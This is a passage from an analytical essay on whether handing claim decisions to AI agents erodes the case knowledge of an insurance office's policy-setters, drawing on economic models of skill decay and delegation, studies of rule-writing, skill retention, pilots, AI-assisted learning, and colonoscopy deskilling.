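In the simulation, the organisation bears all the harm from its errors and foresees exactly how skill will fade. It still does better overall with the strong checker. Over a long history of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent with the weak checker, even though it misses more during failures (41.3 per cent against 23.0). An arrangement can therefore run down the skill it depends on and still be the right choice on average. Someone who objects to policy-level direction on these grounds has to argue that periods of failure matter more than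 the average, or that the organisation isn't counting all of the harm.

An insurer probably doesn't bear all the harm from its errors. When the claims office wrongly refuses to pay for a floor, most of the loss falls on the woman who owns it. Gan and Gan also simulate an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm. With the medium checker, it keeps a skill of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for an organisation that bears all the harm, and it finds 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent. The office therefore has a reason to keep less case knowledge than would be best for everyone, however well its managers understand how skill decays.

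Guaranteeing a minimum level of skill need not add much to costs. In the simulation, requiring that people can always find at least half of the errors unaided adds nothing to costs with the weak or medium checker, and about 15 per cent with the strong one.

The result depends on people and machines supplying evidence of the same kind. If reviewers were useful only when the checker failed, greater accuracy while it was working wouldn't by itself make them less valuable. Some tools make expertise more valuable. For instance, a list of every word the agents had to interpret is most useful to someone who can tell which readings would hurt people. In Gan and Gan's formulas, skill and checking always substitute for each other if the organisation tolerates false alarms on more than about 2.3 per cent of sound items. Under a stricter limit, each can make the other more valuable while detection is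 still low.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to let skill go and retrain people when it needs them. Gan and Gan reply with a short calculation. Suppose that the reviewers need a skill of 1 to meet some target, that they keep 90 per cent of their skill from one period to the next, and that training begun when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Reviewers who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and miss the target three times before the training helps. To have 1 left at the fourth decision they must start with

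1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

From there they fall to 1.235, 1.111 and 1, just as the new training takes effect. The organisation needs a smaller reserve if earlier trainees are due to finish in the meantime. If those trainees added 0.1 each period, they would exactly replace the loss, and a starting skill of 1 would be enough. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice.

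The reviewers in Gan and Gan's model look for errors of a known type, and someone can check afterwards whether an item contained one. Policy-setters, by contrast, decide what counts as an error. Their skill at spotting wrong answers might fade faster or slower than their skill at drafting rules, and the model doesn't show which. The reserve calculation applies more readily to policy-setters than the detection figures do, because it requires only that a skill fades and that training takes time to work.

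It also starts from the moment when the organisation knows that the checker has failed. The nearest thing to a checker in the claims office is an AI system that flags doubtful readings of the policy. If a new kind of claim arrived and the system wrongly flagged nothing, the office would get no warning of the failure. Suppose eight periods pass before anyone notices, and training takes four more. For the six to have a skill of at least 1 throughout the twelve periods, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9¹¹, or about 3.19, which is more than double the reserve they would need if the failure were noticed immediately.

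Unnoticed failures also weaken the incentive to rebuild skill. Gan and Gan compare checkers that are out of action a fifth of the time, either in brief random lapses or in long spells. With brief lapses, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 to the organisation at any time. With long spells, it is worth only 1.98 while the checker works but 4.38 during a failure, so the organisation should invest heavily once a failure begins. A bad rule can last for years, so it is more like a long spell. But policy-setters who don't know a rule has failed will go on investing as though it still worked.

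### The right to decide and the ability to decide

A policy-setter who has lost her case knowledge keeps all of her powers. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they barely influence.

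In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one project would be very bad for each of them. If the superior's investigation succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If it doesn't, she accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, because his favourite is usually tolerable and her own guess might be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority, although she could still overrule him.

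Suppose that she knows enough to choose with probability *E*, that he knows enough to propose something with probability *e*, and that his favourite project gives her on average a fraction *α* of the benefit *B* that she would get from her own. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If *B* is 100, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8, a superior who knows enough 60 per cent of the time can expect a benefit of 88.8, and her subordinate effectively decides 36 per cent of the time. If her knowledge fades until she knows enough only 10 per cent of the time, her expected benefit falls to 74.8 and he effectively decides 81 per cent of the time, though her formal authority hasn't changed. If his aims were closer to hers, with *α* at 0.95, the same loss of knowledge would lower her expected benefit only from 94.2 to about 87.

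Suppose an AI system drafts amendments to the claims policy and the six policy-setters approve them. On this account, a policy-setter who can't tell a good draft from a bad one does best to sign it. Unlike someone with approval fatigue, she would gain little from reading more carefully, because she lacks the information to judge the draft.

Aghion and Tirole also distinguish *hard* information, which the other party can verify at once, from *soft* information, which she can only treat as a suggestion. Case knowledge probably affects which kind a policy-setter receives. If the AI system reports that a plumber's invoice shows a clean break, a former handler can check this by looking at the invoice, but the successor from the data team can only treat the report as a suggestion.

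The superior in the model loses control, but a subordinate who expects to be overruled less puts more effort into finding good projects. An AI agent's effort presumably doesn't depend on that expectation, so the claims office can't count on this benefit, though it does get speed.

Aghion and Tirole also conclude that a superior should keep the decisions she already understands well from experience, because a subordinate's initiative adds little there. They treat her experience as fixed, but if delegating a decision erodes it, the case for keeping that decision weakens after she hands it over. Suppose that after five years the claims office asked whether the six knew enough to take back some of the difficult claims. It might correctly find that they didn't and conclude that delegation had been right all along, even though delegation had caused them to lose the knowledge.

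In the paper, the arrangement closest to directing AI through policy is *contingent delegation*. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior can stop or reverse him later at some cost. She does so only if she discovers that his action causes a large loss, and people who set policy without case knowledge may not discover it.

### Courts that choose what to learn from

Economists have modelled rule-makers who can learn only from cases, with courts as the usual example. The models assume, as Callander and Clark put it, that judges can't be sure how to resolve some patterns of fact without seeing them closely in a real case. Because this is an assumption, the models can't show that rules need cases, only what happens to the supply of lessons if they do.

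In *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti 2012), a court can investigate each new problem or decide it by its similarity to earlier ones. The paper's 2010 working version sets out the mechanics, which can be applied to the claims office. Suppose that leaks last up to 100 days and that the right cut-off between paying and refusing is unknown. The office has established that it should pay for a leak of 20 days and refuse one of 80. A claim then arrives for a leak of 50 days. The office can investigate it fully at a cost *C* and learn which side of the cut-off it lies on, or decide at once from the earlier cases, which costs nothing but risks a wrong decision that would cost *L*.

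A quick decision on the 50-day claim has an even chance of being wrong, so its expected cost is half of *L*. At 21 days the chance of a mistake is tiny, so investigating wastes money. A sensible court therefore always decides some cases by precedent, however cheap investigation is, and learns nothing from them.

If *C* is no more than half of *L*, the court keeps investigating until it finds the cut-off. If *C* is higher, the court may investigate for a while for the sake of future cases, but it eventually stops with some errors still in the law. It then decides every case by precedent, so those errors are permanent. For example, if *C* is 60 per cent of *L* and each period of delay reduces the weight given to a loss by 10 per cent, the court stops, under Baker and Mezzetti's formula, once the uncertain range is about nine days wide.

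If a claims office's agents decide every case and send nothing up, its six policy-setters are in that final state from the first day. The court reached it by weighing the cost of another investigation against the value of a better rule, a comparison the six may never have made. The comparison could also favour more learning than before, since an agent can examine a long file for a fraction of what a handler's time costs. Cheaper investigation would then improve the rules, provided that the agents' findings reached someone who revised the policy.

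The model makes the court's task easier in other ways. Its judges share one set of aims, their investigations always give the right answer, and the court lasts for ever and forgets nothing, so the model leaves out decay and non-formation. Baker and Mezzetti also assume that the relevant facts reduce to a single scale, such as the length of the leak, and that the court knows which scale to use. The kitchen floor claim is hard because length may be the wrong scale, if what matters is whether the owner could have noticed the leak. An office that investigated claims only to find the right number of days could set its cut-off perfectly and still refuse people it should have paid.

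Cases arrive at random in that model, so the court's rules affect which cases it examines but not which disputes arise. *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, a court regulates firms whose production harms their neighbours, without knowing how serious the harm is. The firms adjust their output to current law, and the disputes that reach the court depend on those choices. A broad ruling gives everyone certainty but may entrench a mistake, while a narrow one leaves the matter to a later court that may know more. The value of leaving it depends on whether suitable cases will come.

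Difficult cases tend to stop coming. As the law develops, firms have less and less reason to do anything legally controversial, so the law settles with some questions unanswered and possibly with bad results. Something similar could happen in the claims office if a refusal became so predictable that owners of empty houses stopped claiming for slow leaks. The six would see fewer difficult claims and might conclude that the policy had improved.

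Parameswaran notes that his conclusions may extend to rule-makers outside the courts who face the same limits. One of those limits is that a court has to wait for a dispute before it can change policy. The six can rewrite the policy whenever they like and can search the files for claims. They are therefore better placed than a court to escape the problem, although there are no files on people who never made a claim.

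Changes in behaviour can also speed up learning. Cameron and Kornhauser, in *Learning the Law Together*, model a judge and litigants who learn about the best rule case by case. When existing law leads litigants to change what they do, more of the cases bring new information, and the judge reaches the best rule sooner. The two models disagree about the result partly because people can respond to a rule either by avoiding the uncertain area or by producing new cases within it. Some claimants might give up, for example, while others might start to describe every leak as sudden.

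### Whether bad rules bring cases back

One argument against the self-erosion claim is that bad rules attract challenges. In a 1977 model that Baker and Mezzetti summarise, the economist Paul Rubin assumed that people go to court over inefficient rules and settle disputes under efficient ones, because they gain more by overturning an inefficient rule. In the model, courts therefore review bad rules more often than good ones, and the law improves even if judges decide at random.

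When people challenge bad rules more often than good ones, most rules can end up good even if judges never learn anything. Suppose that each year people challenge 40 per cent of the bad rules and 10 per cent of the good ones, and that a court with no expertise decides each challenge by tossing a coin between a good rule and a bad one. Each year, 20 per cent of the bad rules become good and 5 per cent of the good rules become bad, so the share of good rules settles at 80 per cent.

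The same arithmetic can also favour bad rules. A good rule can provoke many complaints, for example from dishonest claimants it correctly refuses, while a bad rule that pays them provokes none. If people challenged 10 per cent of good rules but only 2 per cent of bad ones, the law would settle with about 17 per cent good rules. The court decides by coin toss in both cases, so the difference comes only from how visible the errors are.

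Challenges also affect case knowledge, because they return cases to the people who write the rules. In Gan and Gan's accounting, skill settles where each period's losses equal what practice and training add. If people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and returning cases add 0.1, skill settles at 1. If half of those cases stop coming back, the rest add only 0.05, and skill settles at 0.5.

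When errors are visible, a fall in skill partly corrects itself. The six write worse rules, more claimants appeal, and the six relearn some of what they had forgotten by seeing the appeals. Their case knowledge would drop after the agents started work and then level off, perhaps at a tolerable level. Claimants would still be harmed, since every appeal begins with a wrong decision. When errors are silent, worse rules produce more wrong decisions but no more appeals, and nothing slows the decline. The claim that policy-level direction erodes itself would then hold in full.

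How well the correcting process works in real courts is uncertain. Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, model judges who change rules to suit their own preferences. In their model, the rules are unstable and rarely become efficient, and the selection of disputes for litigation doesn't change this. This objection is weaker in an office where six colleagues roughly agree on their aims. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, followed 465 rulings by American state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005 on whether the economic loss rule applied to construction disputes. The rule broadly stops people from suing in tort for purely financial losses. The law didn't settle, and it developed differently in different states. This is some evidence that courts don't reliably converge on one good rule, although the study covers only one doctrine, and states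 might differ for good reasons.

An organisation can also shut off the correction unintentionally. Parameswaran and Samuel (2025), in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants*, show that plaintiffs may have reason to settle or abandon a claim even when going to court would cost them nothing, which leaves the law unclear. Defendants with a long-term interest may instead provoke a test case. The claims office could easily settle disputes as those plaintiffs do. If an agent handles complaints and can make goodwill payments, it can pay the woman with the ruined floor, close the file and leave the policy unchanged. She is satisfied and has no reason to press for a clearer rule that she will probably never need again, though a landlord with 300 flats might.

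Both processes can operate in the same office. Complaints rarely reveal wrongful payments, so revisions based on complaints will tend to make the policy more generous. Eventually the monthly sheet will show that payments have risen, and a manager will ask the six to tighten the policy. The sheet doesn't show which payments were mistakes. Unless one of the six opens the paid files and can recognise a claim the office should have refused, they will have to guess which words to change.

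## Experiments on learning from cases and losing practice

Opening the paid files might also change what the six want from their policy. Hart thought that people settle their aims by meeting cases, and a small study found some software developers doing so. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine developers who build products on language models to write rules for judging one model's answers. The answers listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants thought aloud while spending up to 40 minutes with a tool that suggests rules, collects the user's verdicts on the answers (good or bad), and looks for automatic checks that match those verdicts.

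Five of the nine participants wanted to add rules when they saw kinds of bad answer they hadn't expected, and they also reinterpreted rules they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but later accepted answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading is partly how they work out what those criteria should be.

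Participants had much the same trouble with hashtags as with "gradual". Two participants wrote a rule against hashtags. One thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while the other was happy for it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so enforced only the more lenient reading. The stricter participant could say exactly what they meant only after grading several answers.

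Participants generally skimmed all 100 answers before writing any rules, yet they changed their minds while grading answers one at a time. This suggests that deciding cases teaches people something that skimming doesn't. But grading also took longer, and careful reading might have worked just as well. Shankar and colleagues had no comparison group that thought about the rules for 40 minutes without grading anything, and they didn't test whether the later rules were better. Someone who relaxes a rule after seeing the model break it repeatedly may have come to understand her aims better, or may just have got used to the model's mistakes. Policy-setters who decided claims without seeing the agents' answers would be less likely to relax a rule because they had got used to the agents' mistakes.

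Shankar and colleagues doubt that a longer session would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which answers people happened to see. If they are right, years of past casework won't permanently settle a policy-setter's aims, since new kinds of claim will raise new questions. Still, an experienced handler may have answered most of the questions that claims raise long ago. The study can't show how much she has left to learn, because its nine participants were new to their task.

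The same paper compares two ways of choosing automatic checks. In one, a program chose the checks by itself, using every graded output. In the other, people picked the criteria and the researchers' own tool used only 16 graded outputs. On a set of product descriptions, the four checks chosen with human help caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs, while the program's nine checks caught 49 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms. On a set of medical records, both methods caught 33 per cent. The methods differed in other ways, but the result fits the lesson of the Hodgkin's disease study that a formula works better when somebody knows what to look for.

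### Drafting rules with and without cases

In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 68 students in two university classes, who wrote rules on using generative AI in their coursework. The researchers split each class at random. One group used PolicyCraft, a website where people describe cases, vote on whether the class should allow each one, and revise the rules to match. The site flagged a rule if the vote on a case went against it. The comparison group used a version for writing and discussing rules, with no tools for cases. After three days, each group voted on its own rules.

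| | Class 1, no case tools | Class 1, case tools | Class 2, no case tools | Class 2, case tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average disagreement | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The disagreement score is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when a group splits evenly. If a share *p* of voters supports a rule, its score is

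−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

so a rule that 90 per cent of voters support scores 0.47. Students with the case tools agreed more in both classes. In the second class, however, they produced only one more popular rule than their classmates (eight against seven). The main difference there was that they spent less effort on rules that most of the group didn't want.

A specific case prompted 53 per cent of the edits and new rules in the groups without the case tools, compared with 58 per cent in the groups with them. The difference was larger for cases that somebody else had shared, which prompted 19 per cent of changes without the tools and 32 per cent with them. PolicyCraft seems to have helped mostly by helping students share cases. The six policy-setters could share cases through a file of difficult claims, even if only one or two of them still did casework.

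A rule's popularity with the people who wrote it is a weak test of its quality. Kuo and colleagues also asked students from outside the classes to rate the popular rules without knowing how each set was written, and found no significant difference between the sets. Some raters thought the case-based rules told students more clearly what they could do, while others thought there was too much to keep track of. The two instructors, who were among the paper's authors, also disagreed. One thought the case-based set was much better, while the other found it more nuanced but repetitive and couldn't choose. The complaints are similar to Schauer's worry that people who write rules with particular cases in mind will fit them too closely to those cases.

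Nobody applied the finished rules to new cases, which would have tested that worry directly. The students in each group also influenced one another, so the study in effect compares four groups, which provides far less evidence than 68 independent people would.

The students also judged only descriptions of cases, and none had to decide what should happen to a real classmate who had used a chatbot. The results therefore support the modest version of the first link, that rules improve when their writers consider cases, more than they support sending the six back to casework. Real cases may still be useful. PolicyCraft included AI assistants that could invent cases, but the 32 students with access to them used them only 26 times in total, and some complained that the invented cases were too similar and less reliable than real ones.

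### What fades without practice

Other experiments concern the third link, that case knowledge fades. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined studies of what happens when trained people stop using a skill. In their main analysis, which covers 178 results from 8,719 participants, scores after a gap were on average 0.95 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person after the gap would do worse than about 83 per cent of people had done at the end of training.

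Losses were generally larger after longer gaps, but the pattern was uneven. The average loss was 1.01 after gaps of one to seven days, and only 0.65 after gaps of one to three months. It was above 1 after more than a year, but that figure comes from three results. Half of the results are for gaps of one to seven days, and 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories. The analysis is therefore good evidence that unused skills fade, but it gives little idea of how much a claims handler would lose in five years.

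It found a larger average loss on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than on physical tasks (0.75). Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of 1,344 results, also found that accuracy fades faster. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

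That analysis covers only skills that involve physical movement, so its rates may not hold for claims. If people lost a constant share of their accuracy each month, losing half in 6.5 months would mean losing about 10 per cent a month. Gan and Gan assumed the same rate per period when they calculated how much skill to hold in reserve. A policy-setter who returned to casework after a year might also get through files almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes, which the office could miss if it judged her by her pace.

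There are reasons to think the six would lose less than these averages suggest. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which analysed 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the skill during the gap, but the six discuss claims every day, and earlier research found that mental rehearsal preserves cognitive skills better than physical ones.

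They also start with far more practice than most experimental subjects. A handler who decided 900 claims a month for ten years decided 108,000 in total. Researchers have long thought that practising a skill well beyond mastery protects it, but Arthur and colleagues had information on such practice for only 30 of their results, and the amounts varied little.

### Pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots with a comparable amount of experience, averaging nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers varied how much automation was available. Only two ever practised flying with all the automatic aids off, yet the group mostly controlled the aircraft well by hand.

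The 16 pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. None practised navigating by radio beacons alone, but 15 could still tune in a beacon and 15 could fly to one. However, four failed to set the course for their final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots remembered how to use the equipment but had failed to keep track of where they were and what needed to happen next.

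The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly switched off the system that would have warned of them. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't investigate properly. When the altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 checked another one. All five who didn't check strayed from their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did. When the heading indicator was faulty, only nine pilots worked out the problem. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings in refresher training did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults. Practice on old claims might be inadequate for the same reason.

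Most case knowledge resembles the skills that the pilots found hard. Claims work needs almost no hand control, and accuracy matters more than speed. Knowing that a refused claim for a wet floor tends to be followed by a claim for mould in spring is like knowing what comes next on a flight. Recognising a bad rule is like diagnosing a faulty instrument with no other instruments to compare it against.

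Case knowledge also includes trained perception, such as a handler's ability to tell from a photograph how long a floor has been damp. This resembles neither group of skills, and Arthur and colleagues didn't focus on it, while Casner and colleagues didn't separate it out. She might keep that ability for years even as her sense of how claims develop fades.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in attention accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep these skills by following closely what the computer does. If so, a policy-setter might keep some case knowledge by working through the agents' decisions, without making them herself. But anyone whose mind wanders in a simulator is likely to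 make mistakes there, however well she has kept her skills. The study also didn't measure how good the pilots had once been, though all 16 reported thorough early training with beacons, which makes forgetting a likely explanation for their errors.

### Practising with an AI that supplies answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could get the correct answer just by asking. The others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

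| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no earlier AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by asking the AI. This excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they tested everybody before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

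The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and adults don't forget fractions that quickly, so the results can't be evidence of the kind of decay that matters for the six. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels like more effort to people who have just had instant answers, and that these people have missed the chance to find out what they can do. A policy-setter used to neat summaries might likewise give up too soon on a confusing file. But she has a professional reason to persist, whereas the participants would receive about three dollars whether or not they tried. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

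How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the repeated fractions experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two sets of users may have differed in other ways.

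*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a school trial that avoided that difficulty by giving students different tools. High school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later took an exam without it. Those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than students who had practised without AI. A version designed to guide students through problems avoided at least some of the harm. This is another reason for summaries of hard claims to leave the decision to the reader, especially one who is still learning the work.

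### Veterans and newcomers

The AI trials are more relevant to the successor from the data team than to the six. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who are still forming a skill from those who are using one they already have. Controlled studies mostly test students and novices. Records of AI use at work mostly cover skilled workers, but they don't show what those workers learn. An assistant that takes over the effortful parts of a task may also remove the part a learner would have learned from.

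A person skilled at one task can still be a novice at another. In Shen and Tamkin's small trial, published in January 2026, programmers were learning a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them, so they count as learners however much other code they had written. The six would also be learners when claimants begin to send photographs retouched by an image generator. If the agents handle all of those claims from the start, even the veterans may never learn to judge them.

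None of these experiments follows experienced rule-writers after they stop deciding cases. Most of the AI trials lasted minutes or weeks. Casner and colleagues tested experienced practitioners, but only once, and the colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite was observational. The experiments also didn't change the cases while people were away, so they largely don't test whether people's knowledge goes out of date.

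A suitable trial would take people who had recently moved from casework to policy, have a random half of them keep deciding some claims, and test everyone a year later on new claims and on rules they had drafted. By a common rule of thumb, it would need about 16/*d*² people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. If giving up casework lowered scores by 0.95 standard deviations, the average in Arthur and colleagues' analysis, 18 people in each half would be enough, or six offices with six policy-setters each. If it lowered them by only 0.38, the trial would need 111 in each half, or 37 such offices. Comparing whole policies would take even more offices, because colleagues who draft a policy together produce only one policy to compare.

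## Evidence from workplaces that handed over decisions

No workplace appears to have run a trial like that. The closest measurements come from hospitals, where AI now helps some doctors with visual searches. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI in the three months before the installation with those they performed without it in the three months after.

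Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopy patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Only four of the doctors improved. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

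### What else changed in Poland

The centres chose at random which days to use AI, but only after they had installed the system. All four installed it within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison centre without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors may have been tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which might have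 shown whether they were hurrying.

The later group of patients was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but it included more men, who have more. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall of about the same size. They could adjust less well for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. People from the waiting list may also have been healthier in ways nobody recorded.

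On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found without any help a few months earlier. In a separate randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, so the Polish doctors should have reached about 34 per cent with it if nothing else had changed. Either something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, was lowering detection on all days, with or without AI, or the doctors had become less careful even while the AI was running.

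The fall also varied widely between centres and between doctors. The rate at the centre that started highest fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent, while the rate at the centre that started lowest fell only from 21.7 to 20.9. This pattern would appear if the high early rates were partly luck. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients. The women account for 26 of those 40, although they performed only 27 per cent of the later colonoscopies. A general loss of skill would probably have been more even.

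Even if the AI did cause the fall, forgetting is a poor explanation for it, because the doctors had hardly stopped practising. They performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 648 in the second, not counting any among the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits. In *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who helped to lead the study, similarly guessed that the doctors had got used to looking for the green box that the AI draws around a growth, and paid less attention when no box could appear. He and his colleagues hadn't expected the result, so they had collected no data on the cause.

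In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it would need if the AI failed. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

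If policy-setters in the claims office have changed their habits rather than forgotten what they knew, they may recover quickly once somebody points out the problem. But a change of habit can also spoil the work of people who still decide cases. A policy-setter who decides fifty claims a month, knowing that agents decide the other 199,950, might look at her fifty less closely than she used to.

### Looking for the same fall elsewhere

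In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and found no loss of skill after the AI was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure | Odds ratio, after against before |
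|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 6 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 7 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The percentages are the share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma or cancer (in Poland) or a polyp at least 5 millimetres across (in Norway). A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall. The last column gives the ratio between the odds of finding one before and after the doctors used AI, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means no change.

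The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was helping them, but there is no good evidence that it taught them anything lasting. Their detection rate without AI rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but three of the seven performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, and those three had below-average rates to begin with. The odds ratio is almost exactly 1 after adjustment for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

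Six experienced doctors were too few to rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. An odds ratio of 0.76, at the bottom of the interval, would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same at about 0.06 per patient, so the growths that the doctors missed may have been mostly small. The Norwegian measure excludes anything under 5 millimetres. Both results could be correct if doctors used to AI overlook small growths but still see large ones.

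Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed colonoscopies for three years at a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. Three years is much more useful than three months for judging slow decay. However, this was a single centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. The doctors also still did a good deal of unaided work, as the doctors in Poland had, so the study can't show what happens to people who stop working unaided.

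A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different danger. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, along with more of the larger adenomas. The letter attributes this to the AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. The study matched patients but did not assign them at random, so people with more serious disease may have ended up in the group without AI. If the letter's explanation is right, any system that flags doubtful readings of a policy could distract people in the same way. The six might spend their time on forty flagged words and never ask whether the office should exclude gradual damage at all.

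None of this means that hospitals should give up the AI. In a study of American veterans' hospitals, detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at sites that randomly received an AI system and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 at the rest, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. That is a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. The researchers didn't measure what the doctors could do without the AI. Suppose they lost six points on days when it was off, as in Poland. A hospital would still come out ahead if the AI worked more than about 55 per cent of the time, because

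4.9 × 0.55 ≈ 6.0 × 0.45

This figure is rough because it combines two countries with very different starting rates. But an AI system that is nearly always available can make up for a fairly large loss of unaided skill.

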